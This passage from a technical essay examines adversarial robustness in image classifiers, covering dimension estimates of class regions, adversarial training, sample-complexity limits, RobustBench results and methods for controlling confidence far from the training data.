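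### Eighteen networks of different robustness

If a large perceptual manifold makes a network easy to fool, more robust networks should have smaller manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. For the most robust networks, it was still about 250, and the neighbour estimate was about 150. The pattern also held for robust ImageNet networks.

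Dimension varied widely between the classes of a single network, as four of the networks show:

| Robust accuracy | Class | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | average of all ten | 3,060 | noise |
| 43% | frog (highest) | 3,016 | noise |
| 43% | dog (lowest) | 1,397 | noise |
| 60% | dog | 307 | recognisable dogs |
| 60% | horse | 289 | recognisable horses |
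| 71% | horse | 140 | recognisable horses |
| 71% | dog | 133 | recognisable dogs |
| 71% | deer | 80 | recognisable deer |

The most striking result is that the search produced recognisable pictures of animals for a few classes of the most robust networks, even though it started from static and followed only the network's gradient. This result doesn't depend on any estimate of dimension. All the other samples looked like noise.

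The network with 43% robust accuracy is harder to fit into the theory, because its "frog" samples have almost the same participation ratio as those of the network with 0%. A network can therefore become much more robust while the measured dimension remains far from that of photographs.

The second prediction was that smaller perceptual manifolds should be farther from a random point. The search moved static by an average squared distance of up to about 600 for the networks whose manifolds had the lowest dimensions, and close to zero for those with the highest. These distances are upper bounds, because the search isn't designed to find the nearest confident image. For comparison, the expected squared distance between two random images is 512.

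### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between dimension and distance with a simple model, in which a class region is a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a random centre $c$ in the cube. A random image $x$ differs from $c$ by an amount with variance $\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{6}$ in each direction. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ of the directions, so these contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the squared distance. In the other $d$ directions, $x$ is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that distance. Altogether,

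$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

The first term falls from about 509 at $d = 20$ to 2 at $d = 3060$. If the ellipsoid is small, the second term can offset this fall. Salvatore and colleagues plot a total of about 50 for ellipsoids with nearly the full dimension. Since $\sqrt{3060/6}$ is 22.6, a total of 50 at $d = 3060$ requires an $R_{\text{eff}}$ of about 15.6.

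An ellipsoid that large doesn't fit in the input space. One that fits has a half-width of at most 0.5 along each pixel axis, and the squares of these half-widths add up to the sum of its squared semi-axes. That sum is therefore at most $D/4$, or 768, which limits $R_{\text{eff}}$ to $\sqrt{768/d}$.

| Dimension $d$ | First term | Total with $R_{\text{eff}} = 15.6$ | Total with the largest $R_{\text{eff}}$ that fits |
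|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 509 | 509 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 345 | 490 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 51 | 490 |

When the ellipsoids stay inside the cube, raising their dimension from 20 to 3,060 barely brings them closer to a random image. The steep fall in distance in the model comes from ellipsoids that reach far outside the range of valid pixel values.

Real class regions are not ellipsoids. The search did find confident answers very close to static, but the model doesn't show that high dimension is the reason.

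### Why the region always has full dimension

A classifier's probabilities change continuously with the image, so a small enough change to the pixels barely changes them. If a network assigns an image inside the cube to a class with confidence 0.92, it also assigns every image in some small ball around it to that class with confidence above 0.9. That ball has 3,072 dimensions, so every perceptual manifold that contains such an image also has the full dimension of the input space, however robust the network is.

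The images that a person would call a cat also fill a 3,072-dimensional region, because adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat, whichever of the 3,072 values change. A robust classifier must have such a region by definition, since giving the right answer for every change of up to 8/255 per value means giving the same answer throughout a 3,072-dimensional box around the image.

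The estimates of 3,060, 250 or 10 therefore describe the collected images and not the region they came from. A network's samples started as static, so an obvious comparison is with static that nobody has altered. For the participation ratio, one also has to allow for the limited number of samples. As Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show, the usual calculation is heavily biased when samples are few. For $N$ images of pure static it gives about

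$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N}$$

instead of $D$. A similar rough calculation for the neighbour estimate uses the spread of distances between random points.

| Measurement | Reported for the network | A million images of pure static |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, participation ratio | 3,060 | 3,063 |
| CIFAR-10, neighbour estimate | at least 500 | about 450 |
| ResNet-50, participation ratio | over 130,000 | about 131,000 |
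| CLIP, participation ratio | over 135,000 | about 131,000 |
| CLIP, neighbour estimate | at least 3,450 | about 3,500 |

All five reported figures are within about a tenth of what static would give. For ordinary networks and full-size CLIP, the search evidently stopped before it had changed the static enough to affect the estimates much. Two other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues fit this explanation. Samples from ordinary networks have the same power at every spatial frequency, as static does, and their main principal components line up with those of photographs no better than chance.

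The participation ratio of samples from a region is a poor guide to the region's volume. For example, suppose a trivial classifier calls an image "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5, and its confidence reaches 0.9 at an average of 0.536. Static almost always averages very close to 0.5, so only about two in a trillion random images are confidently bright. Gradient ascent from static raises all the values by about 0.036 and stops. The samples are still static, with a participation ratio of about 3,060, even though the region they come from fills only about two trillionths of the cube. This classifier is also quite robust, since changes of up to 8/255 per value can't flip its answer on any image that averages below 0.46 or above 0.54.

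### Static against photographs

The low figures for natural images come from photographs that people chose to take and put in a dataset, but people can recognise a much wider range of images. For example, a person can still find the cat in a photograph that has been shrunk to a quarter of the frame and surrounded with random static. If the original cat photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and the variance of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the altered ones have a participation ratio of about 240, almost exactly the figure for the most robust networks.

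An informal reanalysis posted online raised both estimates for human perception to about 250 by adding noise to recognisable pictures. It also lowered the network's participation ratio to about 3 and its neighbour estimate to about 13 by starting the search from images of one uniform colour instead of static. These low figures measure the region no better than the high ones. A uniform colour is fixed by three numbers, and gradient ascent without added noise turns each starting image into one result, so the results can vary in at most three independent ways. The reanalysis shows that the estimates depend largely on the starting images.

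Salvatore and colleagues found that the participation ratios for CIFAR-10 levelled off as the number of samples approached a million. The neighbour estimates kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, so they treat those as lower bounds, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same. They also repeated the distance measurement for trucks, starting from photographs of other classes. Networks whose "truck" region was far from static also had one far from photographs, though the distances from photographs were slightly shorter. This check matters because attacks start from photographs. It supports their conclusion about distance, but it doesn't test whether samples started from photographs would have the same dimension.

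*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also starts from test images, and looks at subspaces built from adversarial directions. The distance to the boundary grew more slowly than the number of dimensions, and was similar across network designs. This suggests that other classes' regions lie fairly close to photographs in many directions, not only in the most vulnerable one.

### The gibberish prompt

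A meaningless text gave the same dimension as a real one, which suggests that the estimate has little to do with what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. Salvatore and colleagues included the meaningless text to separate the effect of meaning from artefacts of the network's structure. The result fits their view that images matching any text are packed throughout the input space, but it fits equally well with the possibility that the estimate reflects only the static from which every search began.

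The threshold of 0.6 also complicates the comparison, because photographs score only about 0.3 against simple prompts. Most photographs of bedrooms are therefore outside CLIP's perceptual manifold for "a photo of a bedroom". This high-dimensional set consists almost entirely of images that CLIP scores much higher against the text than any ordinary photograph. The experiment shows that maximising similarity doesn't lead towards recognisable pictures, but it is weaker evidence of how CLIP handles inputs that score about as high as photographs.

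The small-image version of the experiment gave a participation ratio of 2,650, below the 3,063 expected from static, so the search must have changed these images more. This shows that the estimate can fall below the value for static. The question is what makes it fall for the robust networks.

### Whether lower dimension causes robustness

The participation ratio drops as the search replaces more of the static with something less random. Suppose each sample is a blend of static and a photograph, and the photographs have a participation ratio of 10. The participation ratio of the blends is about 3,000 when they are 10% photograph, about 1,100 at 25%, and 55 at 50%. If a network's output changes slowly as its input changes, the search has to go farther to reach 90% confidence, so the samples keep less static and their measured dimension is lower.

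A network whose output changes slowly as its input changes is also hard to fool near photographs. This could produce the whole correlation across the 18 networks without either quantity causing the other. It would also produce the link between dimension and distance from static, because both would reflect how far the search had to travel.

With a fixed threshold, the size of the measured region depends on the scale of the network's scores. In a ten-class network, a class reaches a probability of 0.9 when its score is about 4.4 points above each of the others, if those are equal. Halving every score raises the required lead to 8.8 points on the original scale. This shrinks the perceptual manifold without changing the network's answers or its robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust ImageNet networks give correctly classified photographs a confidence of only 60–70%, while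 ordinary ones often give at least 85%. Their ImageNet threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out a more extreme part of a robust network's class region than of an ordinary one's. Choosing a threshold for each network from its confidence on real photographs would remove this difference.

The correlation still has some value, because it could have come out the other way and it held for two datasets with very different input sizes. But Salvatore and colleagues make the stronger claim that robustness requires bringing the dimensions of the two sets together. Testing that would mean training networks specifically to lower the dimension of their perceptual manifolds and seeing whether robust accuracy rises, ideally without training on adversarial images, which changes much else. If shrinking the scores were enough to lower the measured dimension, though, such training could lower it without making a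 network any harder to fool.

### Cutting the input space with random subspaces

Two of the same researchers, Fort and Ganguli, had already measured class regions in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022). Their method relies on how flat surfaces intersect, rather than on the variation in a set of samples. In three-dimensional space, a random infinite line and a random infinite plane almost always meet, while two random lines almost always miss. In general, flat surfaces of dimensions $d_A$ and $d_B$ in $D$-dimensional space typically meet when $d_A + d_B \geq D$.

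One can therefore find an unknown surface's dimension by cutting the space with random flat subspaces of increasing dimension. Fort and colleagues took a training image $x_0$ from outside the target class and $d$ random perpendicular directions. They used gradient descent to maximize the target class's probability, changing $x_0$ only along those directions. They ran this ten times for each $d$, fitted a curve, and found the number of dimensions $d^*$ at which the probability reached 50%. The region's effective dimension is then $D - d^*$.

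For a region that is neither flat nor endless, the method measures how large the region looks from $x_0$. Let $S$ be the region projected onto a sphere of radius 1 around $x_0$, with positions measured from $x_0$, and let $g$ be a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = w(S)^2, \qquad w(S) = \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\max_{x \in S}\, g \cdot x\Big]$$

The effective dimension of a ball of radius $R$ with its centre at a distance $L$ is roughly $D(R/L)^2$, where $D$ is the dimension of the space. In a 3,072-dimensional space, a ball whose radius is half that distance has an effective dimension of 768. The measure therefore gives small or distant regions a low value, even though every open region extends in all directions and so has full dimension in the ordinary sense.

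All ten CIFAR-10 classes had an effective dimension above 3,000 in a network with more than 90% accuracy. Cuts with fewer than 72 random dimensions were enough to turn a photograph of one class into a confident example of another. Fort and colleagues found that drawing $x_0$ from a different distribution had no effect, which makes this stronger evidence for large class regions than samples that began as static. However, the search as they describe it doesn't limit pixel values. The brightness classifier above would also have an effective dimension of about 3,071, because almost any random line reaches an average above 0.536 if followed far enough. A high effective dimension therefore does not prove that a classifier is fragile.

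They compared these results with the dimension of the photographs. For individual CIFAR-10 classes, they report that about 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance and that the participation ratio is about 260. These figures can't both be right, because by the formula in the second section, if $k$ components account for a share $s$ of the variance, the participation ratio is at most $k/s^2$, which is 121 here. Salvatore and colleagues' figure of about 10 is more plausible, but either way the photographs' dimension is far below 3,000.

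### Opposite trends in the two studies

In the 2022 experiments, a higher dimension generally went with a better network:

- Networks trained on more images had higher-dimensional class regions, over a range from 250 to 50,000 images. Adding altered copies of the images raised the dimension further.
- Wider networks were more accurate and also had higher-dimensional regions.
- Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels fitted their training set perfectly and learned nothing general. Their regions had lower dimensions.
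- Among networks of 11 widths, each trained from 15 random starts, those with higher dimensions were less affected by random noise and by 15 kinds of image corruption.

Ensembles were the exception, because averaging the probabilities of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the region's dimension. Fort and colleagues explain this drop as an intersection of the networks' regions, since the average usually passes 50% only when several networks agree. If three networks each have a region with $d^* = 20$, and the regions are randomly oriented, the ensemble's $d^*$ should be about 60. This prediction worked well for small ensembles.

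The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Random corruption and adversarial attacks are different tests, and a network can cope with the first while failing the second completely. The 2022 comparisons also varied width, data and random starts among conventionally trained networks, whereas the 2026 comparisons ranged up to the most robust networks available. But the results do rule out a simple rule that smaller class regions make better classifiers, because training on shuffled labels shrank the regions and left the networks unable to generalise. It is also unclear whether the two methods would rank the same networks in the same order. Applying random cuts to the 18 networks from RobustBench, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1, would show whether the fall in dimension still appears when the samples no longer start from static.

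## Training classifiers on more of the input space

Most of the robust networks on RobustBench are robust because they were trained on photographs that an attack altered just before each training step, while the labels stayed the same. This method has raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74% since 2018, but it trains networks only on inputs very close to the photographs. Other methods train on noise or unrelated pictures to control the output on inputs much farther away.

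### Adversarial training

Adversarial training demands the right answer throughout the tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the data. For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it replaces the loss at the image with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

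Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. With the usual limit of 8/255, the tube around one CIFAR-10 image is a box with 3,072 dimensions, each 16/255 wide. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with a short attack. The version in Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, goes as follows:

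1. Start at a random point in the box.
2. Change every colour value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Move any value that has left the box back to its edge.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then update the weights using the altered image and its original label.

This makes a training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

A linear classifier shows what the extra cost buys, because its worst perturbation is known exactly. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and perturbations can have any length up to $\epsilon$, the worst one points directly against the correct answer, and the loss depends on

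$$y\,(w\cdot x) - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert$$

When the data lie in a flat subspace, the first term depends only on the part of $w$ in that subspace. The second term depends on all of $w$, so gradient descent now shrinks the part perpendicular to the subspace, which ordinary training leaves at its starting value. In the earlier 1,000-dimensional example, removing that part would lengthen the step an attacker needs from 2 to 20.

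### Why random samples can't fill the tube

The tube is far too large to sample by adding random noise to each photograph, though this would take less computation than attacking it. Away from the ends of the brightness scale, each of the 3,072 values can take 17 levels within the limit, so the box around a single photograph contains $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$, different images. Even halving each side of the box and taking one sample from each smaller box would require $2^{3072}$ samples, or about $10^{925}$. The longest training run by Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million. The data's low intrinsic dimension doesn't reduce these numbers.

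Random samples also tend to miss the parts of the box where the network is most likely to be wrong. If the output is linear across the box, with slopes along the $D = 3{,}072$ input values that follow a normal distribution, the worst corner changes the output about $\sqrt{2D/\pi}$, or 44, times as much as a typical random corner. An attack that follows the slope gets close to that corner in ten steps, but it checks only one path through the box, so the network may still be wrong elsewhere in the box.

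A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't need samples throughout the tube, only a training image near each test image. Prach and Lampert worked out how many are enough if some classifier is right for all changes of up to $\delta$ per value. Images of different classes must then differ by at least $2\delta$ in some value. Cut the cube into boxes with sides of length $\delta$. If a test image shares a box with a training image, the two differ by at most $\delta$ and have the same label, and a change of less than $\delta/2$ can't bring an image of another class closer. With

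$$n \ge 37\left\lceil \frac{1}{\delta}\right\rceil^{d}$$

training images in $d$ dimensions, at least 99% of test images share a box with one on average. Protection up to 8/255 requires $\delta = 16/255$, so the bound is $37 \times 16^d$. That is 9,472 images in 2 dimensions, about $10^{26}$ in 20 and about $10^{3701}$ in 3,072.

Photographs occupy only a tiny fraction of the boxes in 3,072 dimensions, so the last figure is far too pessimistic for them. Prach and Lampert made a more realistic estimate by measuring how the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks as CIFAR-10 grows. It shrank as it would for data with about 28 dimensions. At that rate, it would take at least $10^{31}$ training images to bring the typical distance down to about 1.

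### A problem on which every robust learner fails

Prach and Lampert prove that neural networks can't always become robust with far fewer training examples than nearest neighbours need. For any $n$, they construct a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm given $n$ training examples has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

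The inputs have $d = \lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 7$ values. For $n = 50{,}000$, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, $d$ is 23. Each problem in the family works like this:

- The first 22 values are like switches, each set to +1 or −1 at random.
- A table gives a label, +1 or −1, for each of the $2^{22}$ (4,194,304) settings of the switches. There is one problem for every possible way of filling in the table.
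- The 23rd value is the label multiplied by a tiny number, such as 0.001.

A linear classifier that uses only the sign of the 23rd value classifies every unaltered input correctly. So does a classifier that ignores this value, rounds the others to +1 or −1 and looks up the answer in the table. No perturbation shorter than 1 can change the second classifier's answer, but learning it requires learning the table.

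An attacker can set the 23rd value to zero with a perturbation of length 0.001. The learner then has only the switches to go on. It has seen at most 50,000 of the 4,194,304 settings, or 1.2%, and the table's other entries are unrelated to those it has seen. For these it can only guess, so its average robust error is at least

$$\frac12 - \frac{50{,}000}{2^{23}} \approx 49.4\%$$

Enough data would solve any one of these problems. With 23 values, about 10 million random examples would cover 90% of the table. But each additional switch doubles the number of entries, so the data needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

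### How far the construction resembles photographs

In the theorem's constructed problems, accurate and robust classification is possible and networks easily learn to classify accurately, but they can't learn to classify robustly from the same data. So even though people recognise photographs accurately and robustly, and networks easily learn to recognise them accurately, it doesn't follow that networks can learn to recognise them robustly from the same data.

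Photographs need not be this hard to classify. Two photographs that differ in one large feature usually still show the same kind of thing, whereas flipping one switch may or may not change the label, because the table has no pattern. The theorem also averages over every possible table, and some are easier to learn. If the label were the setting that most switches had, for example, an algorithm suited to that rule could learn it from few examples. Robust accuracies of around 70% on CIFAR-10 are far above chance, so photographs must have regularities that a table with no pattern lacks.

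Like the construction, photographs contain a faint signal that identifies the class, as Prach and Lampert's experiments with low-variance components showed. They also ruled out two other explanations for poor robustness, at least for their 1-Lipschitz networks. The first is that the networks are too simple, but a fully connected one achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images for perturbations of length 1, about seven times their usual limit. It did much worse on test images, so it had learned the right answer throughout the tube around nearly every training image, but less often around new ones. The second is that robust designs generalise badly, but by changing only the loss, Prach and Lampert trained the same design either to 93.2% accuracy with a certified robust accuracy of 0%, or to 76.8% accuracy with a certified robust accuracy of 61.7%.

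### More training images

More training images make classifiers more robust, as we would expect if the shortage is of data. Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller subsets so that the total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy, for perturbations of length 0.14. More computation on the same images helped much less.

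The steady gain may come from shrinking nearest-neighbour distances. In 28 dimensions, doubling the number of training images brings the one nearest a test image about 2.4% closer, whatever the starting number. If a classifier improves in proportion, each doubling adds about the same amount. Prach and Lampert offer this as an intuition, but they found that their networks tended to do better on test images with a similar training image.

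The gains can't continue at this rate up to 100%. Certified robust accuracy is 62% with the full training set, and at this rate a million extra images would add about 22 points. The best 1-Lipschitz network Prach and Lampert cite used a million extra images from an image generator and reached 78.1%, a gain of 16 points. The comparison is rough, since that network had a different design and generated images may be less useful than real ones.

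### More computation

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the benefits of larger networks and more images together, using adversarial training and the standard limit of 8/255. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss with a formula of this form:

$$L = \frac{A}{W^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + E$$

$W$ is the number of weights, $M$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. (The full version also adjusts for how closely the generated images resemble real ones.) The first two terms shrink as the network and training set grow, and $E$ remains. According to the fit, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59%, beating it by almost one percentage point.

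Their largest run reached 73.71%. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is also their estimate for people. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. I would treat this compute figure as rough at best, because it extrapolates about a billionfold from a run of just over $10^{21}$ operations. The general conclusion has other support. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training.

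### Perturbed images that fool people

The estimate of human accuracy comes from the 2,629 test images on which attacks fooled the best network. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have been right on every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly match their labels. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Training a network to give the original label for such an image teaches it an answer that people would call wrong. A tube of radius 8/255 is therefore already too wide around some photographs. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

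The attack didn't cause all of the human errors. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals too. The originals were small, blurry photographs, and the people labelling them knew what the study was for. The 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them, since this one targeted the network. The agreement between the human estimate and the fitted limit may be partly a coincidence.

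### The RobustBench standings

On 2 April 2026, the 73.71% network still had the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. (A published result outside the leaderboard is about a point higher.) Earlier entries show how progress has depended on extra training images:

| Year | Extra training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
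| 2019 | yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

On CIFAR-100, the best figure in April 2026 was 42.66%, from a network published in 2023 that labels 75.22% of unaltered images correctly.

Some entries scored lower under stronger tests. One network scored 75.28% against the standard set of attacks, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. A 2020 method called manifold regularisation has a robust accuracy of only 1.35%, so a defence can be based on the data manifold and still leave almost the whole tube unprotected.

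A different network, from 2020, has been proven to give the right answer everywhere in the box for 32.24% of test images. Attacks failed on only slightly more images, 32.64%. But the network labels just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, though less drastically. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and still found a substantial loss. At 8/255, the robust CIFAR-10 networks it covers got between 82% and 94% of unaltered images right. The ordinary reference network gets 99.44% right, and some robust networks matched it when perturbations were limited to a length of 0.5, which is less than a third of the longest allowed at 8/255.

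### A class for random noise

Even if adversarial training worked perfectly on every CIFAR-10 training image, it would fix the classifier's answer in only 50,000 boxes, which together fill about $10^{-3689}$ of the cube. Adding 300 million generated images would raise the share to about $10^{-3685}$. Adversarial training can also affect the classifier's answers outside these boxes, since the searches by Salvatore and colleagues turned static into recognisable animals for a few classes in the most robust networks. But the loss doesn't require this, and it didn't happen for most classes.

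Adding a class for noise constrains the classifier's output on inputs much farther from the photographs. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, argued that classifiers make strange errors partly because they have no way to label an input as an exception. They added an eleventh class of random noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier, with five times as many noise images as photographs. They compared networks with and without the noise class on twelve selections of the training photographs, averaging 50 runs for each.

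Accuracy on ordinary test photographs rose for eleven of the twelve selections, typically by about 1.3 percentage points and at most by 4.65. The networks mistook at most about 5 in 10,000 test photographs for noise. Accuracy fell when the extra class contained images of a single solid colour or a mixture of very different kinds of noise. Overall, the extra class did little harm to ordinary accuracy, but Fan and Yezzi never tested the networks on noise, so they didn't measure how well it works far from the data.

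A network that had learned to recognise static could classify almost all of the input space correctly, because an image drawn at random from the cube almost certainly looks like uniform static. The remaining volume is negligible, but it includes every image with a visible pattern. The network may also still misclassify static that someone has optimised to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues had this problem when they trained MNIST networks with a class for fooling images, and their evolutionary algorithm kept finding new ones.

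Hein and colleagues adapted adversarial training to deal with optimised noise. They lowered the highest confidence an attack could find near each noise image, rather than the confidence at the image itself. They reported much lower confidence far from the data, with little effect on test error. This constrains the classifier in a tube around the noise samples, but as with the tube around photographs, a stronger attack might still succeed there even if the one used in training fails.

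### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure uses real pictures that belong to none of the classes, such as photographs of furniture for a classifier of animals. It needs no extra class. Training adds a second loss for each outlier $\tilde{x}$, where $K$ is the number of classes:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(c \mid \tilde{x})$$

The loss on an outlier is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the loss is 2.30 if each class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one gets 91% and the others get 1% each. The network therefore learns to give the classes similar probabilities when the input is an outlier.

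The method constrains the classifier's output on and around the chosen outliers, which can be much closer to the training photographs than static is. This is useful because, in practice, a classifier is more likely to be given a photograph of an unfamiliar object than static. But photographs of furniture are also natural images, and they fill as little of input space as photographs of animals. The classifier's confidence on sketches, static or fooling images still depends on how it extrapolates from the outliers.

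### Guaranteed low confidence

A guarantee that holds far from all the examples has to come from the classifier's design, since no finite set of outliers can provide it. Meinke and Hein took this route in 2020. Their classifier combines a network's probabilities $q(c \mid x)$ with two simple density models, $p_{\text{in}}$ for the training data and $p_{\text{out}}$ for everything else. If both are given equal weight, the final probability of class $c$ is

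$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\, q(c \mid x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the ratio $r = p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$ limits the confidence to

$$\frac{r + 1/K}{r+1}$$

With ten classes, the limit on confidence is 99% at $r = 100$, 55% at $r = 1$ and 11% at $r = 0.01$. If $p_{\text{in}}$ falls off faster than $p_{\text{out}}$ in every direction, the limit approaches 10% far from the data. Multiplying an input by a large number then makes the classifier less confident, whereas it makes an ordinary ReLU network almost certain. No search can find an input that exceeds the limit, because the limit holds for any network weights.

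The guarantee does not constrain the classifier close to the data. An adversarial perturbation hardly changes $r$, so the classifier can be as wrong and as confident as before throughout the tube. The densities also have to allow high confidence on new photographs, which are not close to the old ones in pixel distance. Prach and Lampert's fit implies that a CIFAR-10 test image is typically at a distance of about 9 from its nearest training image. Adding random noise of about 40 grey levels to every value of a training image moves it just as far, so a density model based on pixel distance that allows high confidence on the new photograph will probably also allow it on the noisy copy.
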